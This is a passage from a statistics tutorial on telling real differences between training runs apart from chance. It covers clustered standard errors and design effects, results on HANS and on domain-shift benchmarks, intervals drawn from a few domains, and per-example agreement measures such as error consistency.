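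The permutation test also needs to shuffle whole templates rather than single examples. For each template, it keeps each run's results together and reassigns them to a random run. This preserves the correlations within templates and removes those between them. In the invented set, every shuffled table has the same spread as the real one, so the p-value is 1.

### What the cross-cluster estimate gives for HANS

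McCoy and colleagues' published figures are enough for a rough calculation on the five templates where word overlap misleads. The squares of the five standard deviations add up to 1,035. If runs did well or badly on each template independently, the standard deviation of their average accuracy would be √1,035/5 = 6.4 points. The observed value is 12. The cross-cluster estimate is therefore

5/4 × (12² − 6.4²) ≈ 128,

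which gives a standard deviation of about 11 points. Rounding in the published figures makes this uncertain by about a point in either direction. The typical correlation between a run's accuracies on two of the templates is about 0.8.

Leaving out the pairs within templates removes very little of the variation. Runs that do well on swapped subjects and objects also tend to do well on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions. BERT runs therefore really differ in how they treat sentences with high word overlap, not just a single template. This pattern across templates is much stronger evidence of a real difference than the range of 0% to 66% on swapped subjects and objects.

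The tendency to succeed or fail together doesn't extend to syntax in general. The five templates share a vocabulary and a purpose. Where the other two shortcuts mislead, average accuracy had standard deviations of only 2 and 4 points. Training on some templates also doesn't reliably help with others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added HANS-like sentences to BERT's training data but withheld some of the templates. When they withheld the swapped pairs, BERT still got all of them right. But when they withheld passives for which the answer is yes, BERT got none of them right, probably because it had learned from other passives to answer no.

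The right cluster size is also debatable. For their tests on people, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen divide HANS into 114 finer categories, which separate "believed" from "thought" and "assumed", for example. If these were the clusters, the average would still include pairs from the same template, and any peculiarity of a template would count as a general difference. Clusters that are too small cause errors in other fields too. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar, 2021) examines economic experiments that match villages or similar units in pairs and treat one of each pair. Most researchers cluster their data by village, which can halve the estimated variance in the usual analysis, where each pair has its own baseline. Clustering 372 such published analyses by pair instead reduced the number of significant effects from 162 to 109.

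### Clustered standard errors and the design effect

Clusters also make a single model's score less certain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a language-model benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Many benchmarks draw their questions in groups, such as several questions about one text. If s_i is the score on question i and s̄ the mean score, Miller's clustered standard error is the square root of

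(naive standard error)² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to do well on all the questions about one text and badly on all those about another, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

With equal clusters, the formula has a simple approximation. Suppose each result has variance v, each cluster has m questions, and r is the correlation between two results in the same cluster. Each of the n results then has a covariance of rv with m − 1 others, so the variance of the mean is

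(1/n²) [nv + n(m − 1)rv] = (v/n) [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text, and MGSM has every mathematics problem in ten languages. The last two columns follow from Miller's ratios and the average cluster size:

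| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error / naive error | Implied r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but is more informative about a model's average performance.

When a benchmark generates many questions from each rule, its effective sample size can be much smaller than its question count. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of around 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation increases the 95% margin of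 error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that they need about 50 clusters, and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. HANS has only 30 templates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval for small benchmarks with clustered questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that models the clusters contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every sample size.

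None of these corrections shows whether training runs differ. A clustered standard error describes how far one model's score might move with new clusters, while differences between runs depend on how results on the same examples vary from seed to seed. ESIM, for example, gets nearly everything right on half of the HANS templates and nearly everything wrong on the other half. If we treat the templates as random draws, its clustered standard error is 0.5/√30, or 9 points, but the standard deviation between its seeds is 0.15 points.

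### Comparing two runs on clustered examples

Applying the design effect of a single score to a comparison of models can adjust the error estimate in the wrong direction. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models each answered the same 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of only 407 for comparisons between groups of prompts. But every model answered every prompt, so a prompt's peculiarities affect all four alike and largely cancel in comparisons between models. The correction for such a comparison should depend on whether the differences between two models cluster.

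Miller's paired formula gives the standard error of the difference between two models' average scores when questions are clustered. Let d_i be the difference between the two models' scores on question i, minus the average difference. One adds up the d_i within each cluster, squares each total, adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by n, the number of questions.

The two runs compared earlier were tested on the same 1,000 examples. A alone was right on 75 and B alone on 45, which put A's lead at 2.7 standard deviations from zero by the sign test, assuming independent examples. Suppose the examples are patches (small images), 20 from each of 50 tissue slides. On each of five slides, A alone is right on 15 patches, and on each of three others, B alone is right on 15. The runs don't differ on the remaining 42 slides. If we treat slides rather than patches as independent, the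 standard error of A's 30-patch lead rises from 11 to 42, so the lead is only 0.7 standard deviations from zero. Eight flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as five to three 73% of the time.

For new patches from the same slides, A is still the better choice. A hospital that wants to use the model on new patients needs the comparison by slide, or by patient if some patients contributed several slides.

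### Video frames and corrupted photographs

Consecutive video frames are often almost identical. Suppose a test set has ten clips of 300 frames each, and the correlation between results within a clip is 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.9 = 270, so the 3,000 frames have an effective sample size of 11. Keeping only every tenth frame leaves it at 11. As the number of frames per clip grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clips divided by the correlation, so adding frames from the same clips cannot raise it much above 11. To test whether runs differ on video in general, one would average the covariances only over pairs of frames from different clips.

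Each corrupted image belongs to two clusters: images made from the same photograph and images with the same corruption. Suppose a test set applies ten corruptions, such as blur and pixelation, to each of 1,000 photographs. The first cluster then has ten images and the second has 1,000. If we care only about these ten corruptions, we need to leave out only pairs of images that share a photograph. If the ten represent image damage in general, we should also leave out pairs that share a corruption.

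D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 ImageNet classifiers on 50,000 different photographs, all heavily pixelated. Because there were so many photographs, the differences between runs should persist on new pixelated photographs. But the images all share one corruption, so they form a single cluster for image damage in general, and a cross-cluster estimate requires at least two clusters.

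## Conclusions from one or a few shifted domains

A domain is a cluster too, and often the largest one in a test set. All images from one hospital share its scanners, laboratory and patient population, so even a million of them are a single observation of how accurate a model is at a new hospital. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compare classifiers on tables of survey answers and medical records. In one task, the classifier predicts whether people on low incomes have public health insurance, and the training and test data differ in disability status. The shifted test set has 817,877 people, and the 95% interval for the best model's accuracy runs from 68.9% to 69.1%. This narrow interval gives no information about accuracy under other shifts, such as a change of state or age group.

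### A better run or a better match

We can write the score of run r in domain d as a sum:

score = μ + a_r + b_d + c_rd + e_rd.

Here μ is the overall mean, and the run effect a_r is how much better run r is than other runs across domains in general. The domain effect b_d is how easy domain d is for all runs. The interaction c_rd is how well run r suits domain d in particular, and e_rd is test-set noise. We assume the four terms are independent, with mean zero and variances σ_a², σ_b², σ_c² and σ_e².

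Suppose three runs take tests at four unseen hospitals:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 90% | 84% | 79% | 88% | 85.25% |
| Run B | 86% | 80% | 75% | 84% | 81.25% |
| Run C | 86% | 87% | 83% | 85% | 85.25% |

At hospital 1, runs B and C are both 4 points behind run A. Run B is worse than run A everywhere, while run C is as good as run A on average but less accurate there. Someone with data only from hospital 1 could not tell these two cases apart. The domain effect cancels when two runs are evaluated on the same test set, and more images reduce the noise, but the remaining gap is the difference in a_r plus the difference in c_rd. Likewise, Jordan's estimator of distribution-wise variance removes σ_e² and returns the sum σ_a² + σ_c².

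Averaging over D domains helps because the interactions partly cancel. The variance across runs of this average is

σ_a² + (σ_c² + σ_e²)/D.

If the run effect has a standard deviation of 1 point, the interaction has one of 2 points, and the test sets are large enough to make noise negligible, the variance of a run's mean accuracy is 5 for one domain, 2 for four and 1.25 for sixteen. The share due to the run effect rises from 20% to 50% to 80%. With one domain, the best of ten runs would be about 3.4 points above average there, but we should expect it to be only 0.7 points above average at the next hospital.

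A single run's average is also an uncertain estimate of its accuracy across domains. The variance of that estimate is (σ_b² + σ_c² + σ_e²)/D, which is often much larger because it includes the domain effect.

To estimate σ_a², we need scores from the same runs in at least two domains. In the model, only the run effect makes a run's scores in two domains vary together, so their covariance across runs equals σ_a². This is the cross-cluster estimate with domains in place of sentence templates.

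### Correlations between shifted test sets

Jordan tested the same 1,000 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of images and compared their accuracy across all ten pairs of sets. The strongest correlation was 0.37 (R² = 0.14), between ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. All other pairs had an R² below 0.01. For ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings, R² was 0.001 (p = 0.34), although there are real differences in accuracy between runs on both sets.

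Test-set noise lowers such correlations. If two sets share no images, their noise is independent and doesn't affect the covariance, but it inflates both variances. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the shares of test-set variance that are distribution-wise variance. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂),

and dividing by the square root corrects for the noise. The correction would be wrong for two versions of the same photographs, such as blurred and pixelated copies, because the noise would then be correlated as well.

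Jordan's results can be roughly corrected for test-set noise. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a single answer has an average variance of about 0.064 across runs. If the figure is similar for shifted images, about 84% of the variance on ImageNet-Sketch (some 50,000 images) is real, and about 61% on ImageNet-R (30,000 images). The R² of 0.14 then becomes 0.27, a correlation of about 0.5. In the model above, the run effect's share of the real variance equals the correlation, not its square, so roughly half of the real variation on these two sets is common to both.

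Jordan's explanation is that ImageNet-R also contains many sketch-like images, so the one clear case of an advantage carrying over involves two test sets with some of the same kind of image. The correlation between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet is only about 0.05 after correcting for noise, with an upper 95% limit near 0.15, so noise is not obscuring a strong relation. Using a single σ_a² is also a simplification, because some pairs of domains have more in common than others.

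The correction is largest for the ordinary validation set, where only about 8% of the variance between runs is real. The correlation between validation accuracy and ImageNet-Sketch accuracy was statistically significant, but R² was below 0.01 before correction and could be as high as 0.15 after it. Runs that are truly better on photographs may therefore differ noticeably on drawings too. But anyone choosing a run by its validation score has only the noisy score, so the uncorrected R² is the relevant one for that choice.

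### Seeds that fail on every shifted set

In other experiments, the same runs do badly everywhere. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same. They made four datasets, from squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, then trained each model on one and tested it on all four. The models started from CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions, and the five seeds changed only how the training examples were divided into batches.

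A vision transformer trained on squiggles had a median accuracy of 97.7% on characters, 99.1% on shapes and 96.7% on photographs, but one of its five seeds did substantially worse on all three. For a ResNet-50 trained on characters, two of the five seeds did substantially worse on all three shifted sets. If failures on different sets were unrelated, the same transformer seed would fail on all three with a probability of 1 in 25, and the same two ResNet seeds with a probability of 1 in 100. Tartaglini and colleagues picked these two cases from eight combinations of model and training set, so the probabilities somewhat exaggerate the evidence, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for both. Some of the other six combinations had a similar gap on one or two shifted sets, but none had it on all three.

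The difference from Jordan's classifiers probably comes from the task. A single rule, comparing the two objects as wholes, solves all three shifted sets, so a run that learns it does better on all of them. No comparable rule would help with both drawings and oddly placed objects.

For a typical good seed, this advantage nearly disappeared on a fourth kind of shift, in which Tartaglini and colleagues used mirror images of the same object as the "different" pairs. Median accuracy for the transformers that had learned from squiggles fell to 51.6% on characters and 51.8% on photographs, close to guessing.

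*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* also reports seeds whose advantage carries over, but only to new inputs from the same dataset. Seeds' results on two halves of 50 inputs each had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 for handwritten digits, depending on how large a change to the input the proof had to cover, and 0.31 to 0.83 for images of Martian frost. The paper concludes that whether a lucky seed stays lucky depends heavily on the dataset, but test-set noise could explain much of the difference. Independent errors on 100 inputs produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. That is small compared with the standard deviation of 20 to 29 points across seeds on digits, but not compared with the 5 to 12 points on frost.

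### Domains and seeds in common benchmarks

Most benchmarks for distribution shift have few domains. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, give these sizes for five widely used image collections:

| Collection | Domains | Images |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 9,991 |
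| VLCS | 4 (older photograph collections) | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | 4 (art, clip art, product pictures, photographs) | 15,588 |
| DomainNet | 6 (including paintings, infographics and quick drawings) | 586,575 |
| Camelyon17 | 5 (hospitals) | 455,954 |

The usual procedure for the first four collections comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the DomainBed benchmark. Researchers hide one domain, train on the others, test on the hidden one, and repeat for every domain. The DomainBed study ran everything three times with new hyperparameters (training settings), initial weights and data splits, and computed standard errors from the three repetitions. It trained 45,900 networks in total. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) also averages three trials per hidden domain and then averages over domains. *INSURE* (2023)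 uses seed 0 for all its main experiments, and separately reports the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation over five seeds for each domain.

This procedure cannot show whether a run that does better on one shifted domain also does better on others, because each network is tested on only one shifted domain. The network tested on sketches was trained on photographs, art and cartoons, so testing on photographs requires another network, whose training data includes sketches. An average over four PACS domains and three trials therefore combines results from twelve different networks.

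Averaging also hides how much single networks vary. If networks with the same hidden domain have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the four-domain averages have a standard deviation of only 1.1, and the standard error over three trials is about 0.6. A small standard error on a PACS average therefore does not show that a single network will be reliable on sketches. Training on one domain and testing on the other three, as Jiang and colleagues did with PACS, gives each run three shifted scores, which makes a run effect measurable.

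Camelyon17, as used in *WILDS*, has one test hospital and one other unseen hospital for validation. Across ten seeds, accuracy at the test hospital has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, with a 95% interval for that standard deviation of about 4.4 to 11.7 points if the scores are roughly normal. This is good evidence that runs differ on images from that hospital, but it doesn't show how much they would differ at another. Ten seeds are too few to tell whether scores at the two hospitals are related, because a true correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time.

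TableShift has 15 tasks with one shift each. Where several domains seemed equally suitable to hold out, Gardner and colleagues tried each and chose from those that caused the largest drop in accuracy for tree-based models. This makes the benchmark demanding, but domains chosen this way are harder than a random one would be.

Gardner and colleagues also tuned and trained five models again with three seeds on three tasks. The binomial 95% intervals of different seeds overlapped in nearly all cases, so they conclude that their results are robust to the seed. Overlap is too lenient a criterion here because all seeds are tested on the same examples. On the task of predicting who receives food stamps, with 48,878 shifted examples, a simple neural network scored 81.5%, 81.7% and 81.1%. The three intervals overlap, but the variance across seeds is about three times the binomial baseline, which is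 borderline significant for three runs. The independent-errors baseline would be even lower than the binomial one.

LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 80.8%, 81.8% and 81.7% on the same task, a variance nearly ten times the binomial baseline. Gardner and colleagues list this case among their exceptions. The shift may not be the cause, because the lowest-scoring seed was also 0.7 to 0.8 points behind the others in distribution. The seed also affected the hyperparameter search, so the runs differ in more than training randomness.

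### Intervals from a handful of domains

Suppose run A leads run B by 3.5, 1, 3 and 0.5 points at four unseen hospitals, and we want to know whether it would also lead at hospitals in general. The average lead is 2 points. The four leads have a standard deviation of 1.47, so the standard error of their average is 1.47/√4 = 0.74 points. This standard error includes both the interaction and the test-set noise, because both make the lead vary from hospital to hospital.

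A standard deviation estimated from four hospitals is very uncertain. The t distribution with D − 1 degrees of freedom accounts for this, and for four domains the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, from −0.3 to 4.3 points, which includes zero. With many hospitals the multiplier would be 1.96, and the interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4. The multiplier is 12.7 for two domains, 4.3 for three, 2.6 for six and 2.3 for ten. One domain gives no interval, because a standard deviation can't be calculated from a single lead.

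Bootstrapping the hospitals gives an interval that is too narrow. When we repeatedly draw four hospitals at random with replacement and average their leads, the middle 95% of the averages runs from 0.75 to 3.25 points, barely half the width of the t interval. Resampling treats the four hospitals as the whole population, which makes the spread too small by a factor of √(3/4), and it does not allow for the uncertainty of that spread. If leads follow a bell curve, such an interval contains the true average only about 80% of the time. Resampling images within each hospital would be worse, because it would leave out the variation between hospitals.

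Econometricians often use the wild cluster bootstrap when clusters are few. For a simple average, it assumes that if the two runs were equally good across hospitals, each hospital's lead could just as well have had the opposite sign. Researchers multiply each lead by +1 or −1 at random, recompute the t statistic, and count how often it is at least as far from zero as the real one. Four hospitals allow only 16 patterns of signs. Run A leads at all four, so only the all-plus and all-minus patterns are as extreme, and the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, the lowest possible with four domains. With five domains the minimum is 0.0625, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six. The t test gives 0.07 for the same data, but it assumes that the leads are normally distributed, and four values are too few to check this.

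Typical improvements are small by this standard. In figures that Naganuma and colleagues take from DomainBed, the best specialized training algorithm beats ordinary training by 1 to 2 points on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. An average gain of 1 point over four domains would be significant in a t test only if the standard deviation of the gains across domains were below 0.63 points.

### When the tested domains are the ones that matter

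A company that owns the four hospitals and will use the model only there should treat the domains as fixed. The interactions are then part of what the company wants to measure, and only test-set noise makes the lead uncertain. Suppose each hospital supplied 2,000 patients, and exactly one of the two runs was right on 10% of them. If patients are independent, the lead at one hospital has a standard error of √(0.1/2,000), or 0.71 points, and the average lead over the four has a standard error of 0.35 points. Run A's average lead of 2 points is then more than five standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence that A is better at these hospitals, though the same results are only weak evidence that it would be better at a fifth.

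Treating domains as random draws makes sense if the claim is about new domains and the tested ones resemble a sample of them. Hospitals may come close to such a sample, though those that share data are probably not typical. The four styles in PACS do not, because its designers chose them and they represent no clear population of styles. A t interval over the four has no obvious meaning, so it is more informative to give the score for each style and limit the claim to those styles. Gardner and colleagues likewise extend their TableShift results to other shifts only insofar as those resemble the ones in the benchmark. With a single shifted domain, such as the unseen camera in the retinal study by D'Amour and colleagues, the data can support a claim only about that domain.

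## What agreement on individual examples reveals

Two runs with the same accuracy may get the same examples wrong or different ones. Comparing their predictions example by example shows which, and can also reveal whether the runs learned different rules. But agreement can mean several things, and most measures of it do not show whether runs differ in accuracy.

### Different answers, different errors and different accuracies

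Here are three invented pairs of runs, each tested on 100 pictures from many classes:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Only A right | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Only B right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| **Answers differ** | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| **Correctness differs** | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Accuracy gap** | 0 points | 20 points | 0 points |

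In every pair the runs give different answers to 26 pictures, but only in pair 2 do their accuracies differ. If A alone is right on b of n examples and B alone on c, the gap is (b − c)/n, while the share of examples on which correctness differs is d = (b + c)/n. Hence

size of the accuracy gap ≤ d ≤ share of examples with different answers.

With two classes, the last two quantities are equal. Low disagreement therefore rules out a large accuracy gap, but high disagreement does not imply one.

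Averaging d over many pairs of runs still doesn't show how much the runs really differ in accuracy. The expected value of d depends only on the per-example error rates e_i, which are the column averages of the table of runs and examples. The two earlier tables of four runs and four examples both have an average d of 2/3, although the standard deviation of accuracy is zero in one and 50 points in the other. Average disagreement does determine how much spread to expect by chance, since the independent-errors baseline is d/(2n).

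### How often BERT and ImageNet runs agree

Across McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs, two runs gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the ordinary MNLI sentence pairs. Most examples had the same result in every run, and the runs split exactly in half on only 8 of the 9,815. If runs with 84% accuracy made their errors on random examples, two of them would differ in correctness on 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 27% of the examples, but they actually differed on at most 6.9%.

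This agreement also limits the spread in accuracy expected from chance. With d at most 6.9%, the independent-errors baseline gives a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, so the best and worst of 100 runs should be no more than about 0.9 points apart. They were 1.2 points apart, which is weak evidence that the runs differ slightly even on in-distribution data.

D'Amour and colleagues measured how often their ImageNet classifiers gave different answers:

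| | ImageNet, error rate | ImageNet, answers differ | ObjectNet, error rate | ObjectNet, answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50s | 24.1% | 16.0% | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| 30 BiT models | 13.8% | 6.4% | 48.0% | 25.3% |

The higher disagreement on ObjectNet adds little to their evidence that some models are systematically better there, though they present the two together. For the ResNet-50s, errors and disagreement both roughly tripled, so the ratio between them hardly changed (0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet). Part of the rise also comes from the choice of classes, because the ResNet-50s already disagreed 24.5% of the time on ImageNet pictures from the classes ObjectNet shares.

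Two ResNet-50s thus give different answers to half of the ObjectNet pictures, although the standard deviation of their accuracy is only about 0.2 points. In most of these cases both answers must be wrong, because exactly one model is right on only about 9% of the pictures (between 5% and 14%, given the rounding of the published figures). This estimate follows from the test-set variance on ObjectNet, which was about 1.7 times the independent-errors baseline.

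### When disagreement equals the error rate

Two runs that each have 10% error could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of examples. Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data with different seeds often have a disagreement rate close to their error rate, and proved that the two rates are equal on average if the runs are calibrated.

The proof works for any number of classes. Let h_k(x) be the share of runs that assign example x to class k, and let y be the correct class. Mean accuracy is the average of h_y(x) over the distribution. Two independent runs agree on x with probability Σ h_k(x)², summed over the classes. If the runs are class-wise calibrated, one can replace the indicator [y = k], which is 1 if x belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, with h_k(x) in an average over examples:

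average of h_y(x) = average of Σ h_k(x)[y = k] = average of Σ h_k(x)².

The mean error rate equals the mean disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues show that this equality requires calibration only in aggregate over the classes, and that the calibration error is an upper limit on the difference between the two rates. The limit is loose. For their 100 CIFAR-10 networks, it was 9.8 points, while the actual difference was 3.0.

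The condition can fail even without distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet pictures but got 24.1% wrong. Where the condition does hold, disagreement on unlabelled data estimates the average error rate. It still doesn't show whether some runs are more accurate than others, because disagreement and error are both averaged over runs.

### Error consistency and shared difficulty

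Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers and people make errors on the same pictures. Two accurate classifiers will often be right together by chance, so they corrected for accuracy. Their measure, error consistency, is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, applied to correctness:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

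Here c_obs is the share of examples on which models A and B are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p_A and p_B, the share expected by chance is c_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B). κ is 1 when the models err on exactly the same examples and 0 when their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance.

The two runs compared earlier on 1,000 examples were both right on 700 and both wrong on 180, so c_obs = 0.88. Their accuracies were 77.5% and 74.5%, so

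c_exp = 0.775 × 0.745 + 0.225 × 0.255 = 0.635,

κ = (0.880 − 0.635)/(1 − 0.635) = 0.67.

Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.79 between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, two networks with quite different architectures, on 160 line drawings. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and a ResNet-50. They conclude that the networks' strategies are similar to each other but different from people's, though they note that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

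For comparing seeds, κ has a serious weakness: c_exp treats all examples as equally hard. Suppose runs have a 10% chance of missing each example in one half of a test set and a 90% chance in the other half, and all errors are independent. Two runs will then match in correctness on 82% of examples, compared with an expected 50%, so κ is 0.64. In general, if runs have the same accuracy and independent errors, with a mean error rate of ē,

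κ = Var(e_i)/(ē(1 − ē)) = 1 − independent-errors baseline/binomial baseline.

For Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 runs, κ is 0.60, although their errors are almost independent after accounting for the difficulty of each picture. κ is high because the same pictures are hard for all the runs, and it gives no reason to think that two particular seeds produced more similar solutions than any other two. Two runs with the same solution would have a κ of zero if their errors were independent and all examples were equally hard, so a κ of zero does not prove that strategies differ, contrary to what Geirhos and colleagues suggest.

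κ is also hard to interpret when accuracies are far apart, which is the case of most interest under distribution shift. If one BERT run gets 60% of the HANS pairs with swapped subject and object right and another gets 5%, their κ cannot exceed 0.07, even if the better run is right on everything the worse one gets right. A run that gets every pair wrong has a κ of zero with any run that gets some right.

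Researchers often reported κ without error bars until Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed how to compute them in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Their method resamples the examples, keeping both classifiers' results on each example together. In their simulations, the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 examples, and they recommend at least 1,000 examples and an accuracy of around 75%. For the two runs above, the interval is about 0.62 to 0.73. They also reanalysed an influential comparison of 52 networks with people. Every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, but people still resembled each other more than networks resembled people.

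Klein and colleagues also interpret κ as the share of results that one classifier copies from another, assuming it draws the rest at random with the same accuracy. But differences in difficulty between examples can produce the same κ without any copying. The same problem affects their significance test, whose null hypothesis is that the classifiers err independently and all examples are equally hard. On a large enough real test set, the test would reject this hypothesis for almost any two runs. A test of whether two runs are unusually similar needs a null hypothesis in which each example keeps its own error rate.

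### Accuracy on a single example

Estimating those rates takes many runs. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, 2021) pre-trained BERT models of five sizes, from Mini to Large, with ten seeds per size, and fine-tuned each model with five seeds, for 50 runs per size. They define instance accuracy as the share of runs that get an example right, which is one minus the per-example error rate, and use it to test whether larger models are worse on some examples.

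Comparing one run of each size can't answer this. BERT-Large was wrong and BERT-Base right on 4.5% of the MNLI examples, but two BERT-Base runs that differ only in the fine-tuning seed also disagree on about 8%. Even with 50 runs per size, the smaller model will look better on some of the thousands of examples by luck. Zhong and colleagues therefore estimate how often luck produces this result:

1. For each example, subtract the small model's instance accuracy from the large model's, and count the examples where the difference is below some negative threshold.
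2. Form two mixed groups, each with half of the small runs and half of the large ones. Any difference between these groups is due to luck.
3. Count the examples where the difference between the mixed groups is below the same threshold.
4. Subtract the second count from the first.

On average, the result is a lower bound on the number of examples where the larger model is truly worse. On every other example, the mixed groups are at least as likely as the real comparison to fall below the threshold, so the control does not undercount false alarms on average.

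The method requires independent runs, but runs fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model are related. Zhong and colleagues therefore combined the five fine-tuned runs from each pre-training seed into one, leaving ten for each model size. With a threshold of −0.4, BERT-Large looked worse than BERT-Mini on 4.2% of examples, against 0.35% for the mixed groups, so it is worse on at least 3.9%. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the data may inflate this estimate by up to a tenth. Mislabelled examples explain only part of the result. One of the researchers checked labels without knowing which group the examples came from, and found that 66% were clearly correct where BERT-Large looked worse, compared with 86% for other examples.

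The design also shows how much each kind of seed contributes to the variance of a single answer. That variance is exactly the sum of two parts: the variance between pre-training seeds, after averaging over fine-tuning seeds, and the average variance between fine-tuning seeds for a given pre-trained model. With only five fine-tuned runs per model, their average is still noisy, which inflates the first part, so Zhong and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise. These are the averages over MNLI:

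| | Pre-training seed | Fine-tuning seed | Share from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mini | 0.017 | 0.036 | 68% |
| BERT-Base | 0.010 | 0.043 | 81% |
| BERT-Large | 0.007 | 0.043 | 86% |

Most of this variation cancels out in overall accuracy. BERT-Base runs with different pre-training seeds disagreed on 10.6% of examples, which corresponds to a variance of 0.053 per answer. If errors were independent, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the observed value was 0.2. The split also doesn't show which seed matters more for shifted accuracy, because that depends on whether errors on different examples occur in the same runs.

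### Examples that flip together

Runs can learn different solutions and still have equal accuracy. In this table, two runs fail on one kind of example and two on another:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Run's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The difference between the runs shows up only in which examples flip together from one run to the next. To find such blocks in a large table:

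1. Subtract each column's average from its cells. What remains is how much worse or better each run did than the average run on that example. Examples with the same result in every run become zeros and drop out.
2. Correlate the columns with each other and sort the examples so that highly correlated ones are next to each other. Here examples 1 and 2 form one block and examples 3 and 4 another.
3. Compare the rows in the same way to find groups of similar runs.
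4. Repeat the analysis on shuffled tables, as in the permutation test, to see how strong a block chance can produce.
5. Check that the block reappears in new runs, or that new examples of the same kind behave the same way.

For step 3, one can measure the similarity of runs A and B by

Σ (x_Ai − e_i)(x_Bi − e_i) / Σ e_i(1 − e_i),

where x_Ai is 1 if run A gets example i wrong and 0 otherwise. Unlike κ, this corrects for the difficulty of each example. If the e_i come from the same R runs, the average over all pairs of runs is always −1/(R − 1), whatever the data. Only the differences between pairs are informative. In the table above, the similarity is 1 for runs 1 and 2 and for runs 3 and 4, and −1 for every other pair.

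If some runs are worse overall than others, all hard examples will tend to flip together. Subtracting each run's average as well removes most of this effect. Any blocks that remain suggest that runs differ in the kinds of errors they make.

Step 4 matters because large tables contain many coincidences. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs disagreed on 2,763 MNLI examples, which form 3.8 million pairs. If two examples are each missed by only one of 100 runs, there is a 1% chance that the same run missed both, which would make them perfectly correlated. Near-duplicate examples also flip together, as the sentences from one HANS template do. A block of correlated examples shows that runs treat some kind of input differently, but people still have to work out what the examples have in common and whether a rule explains the difference.

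### Differences inside the networks

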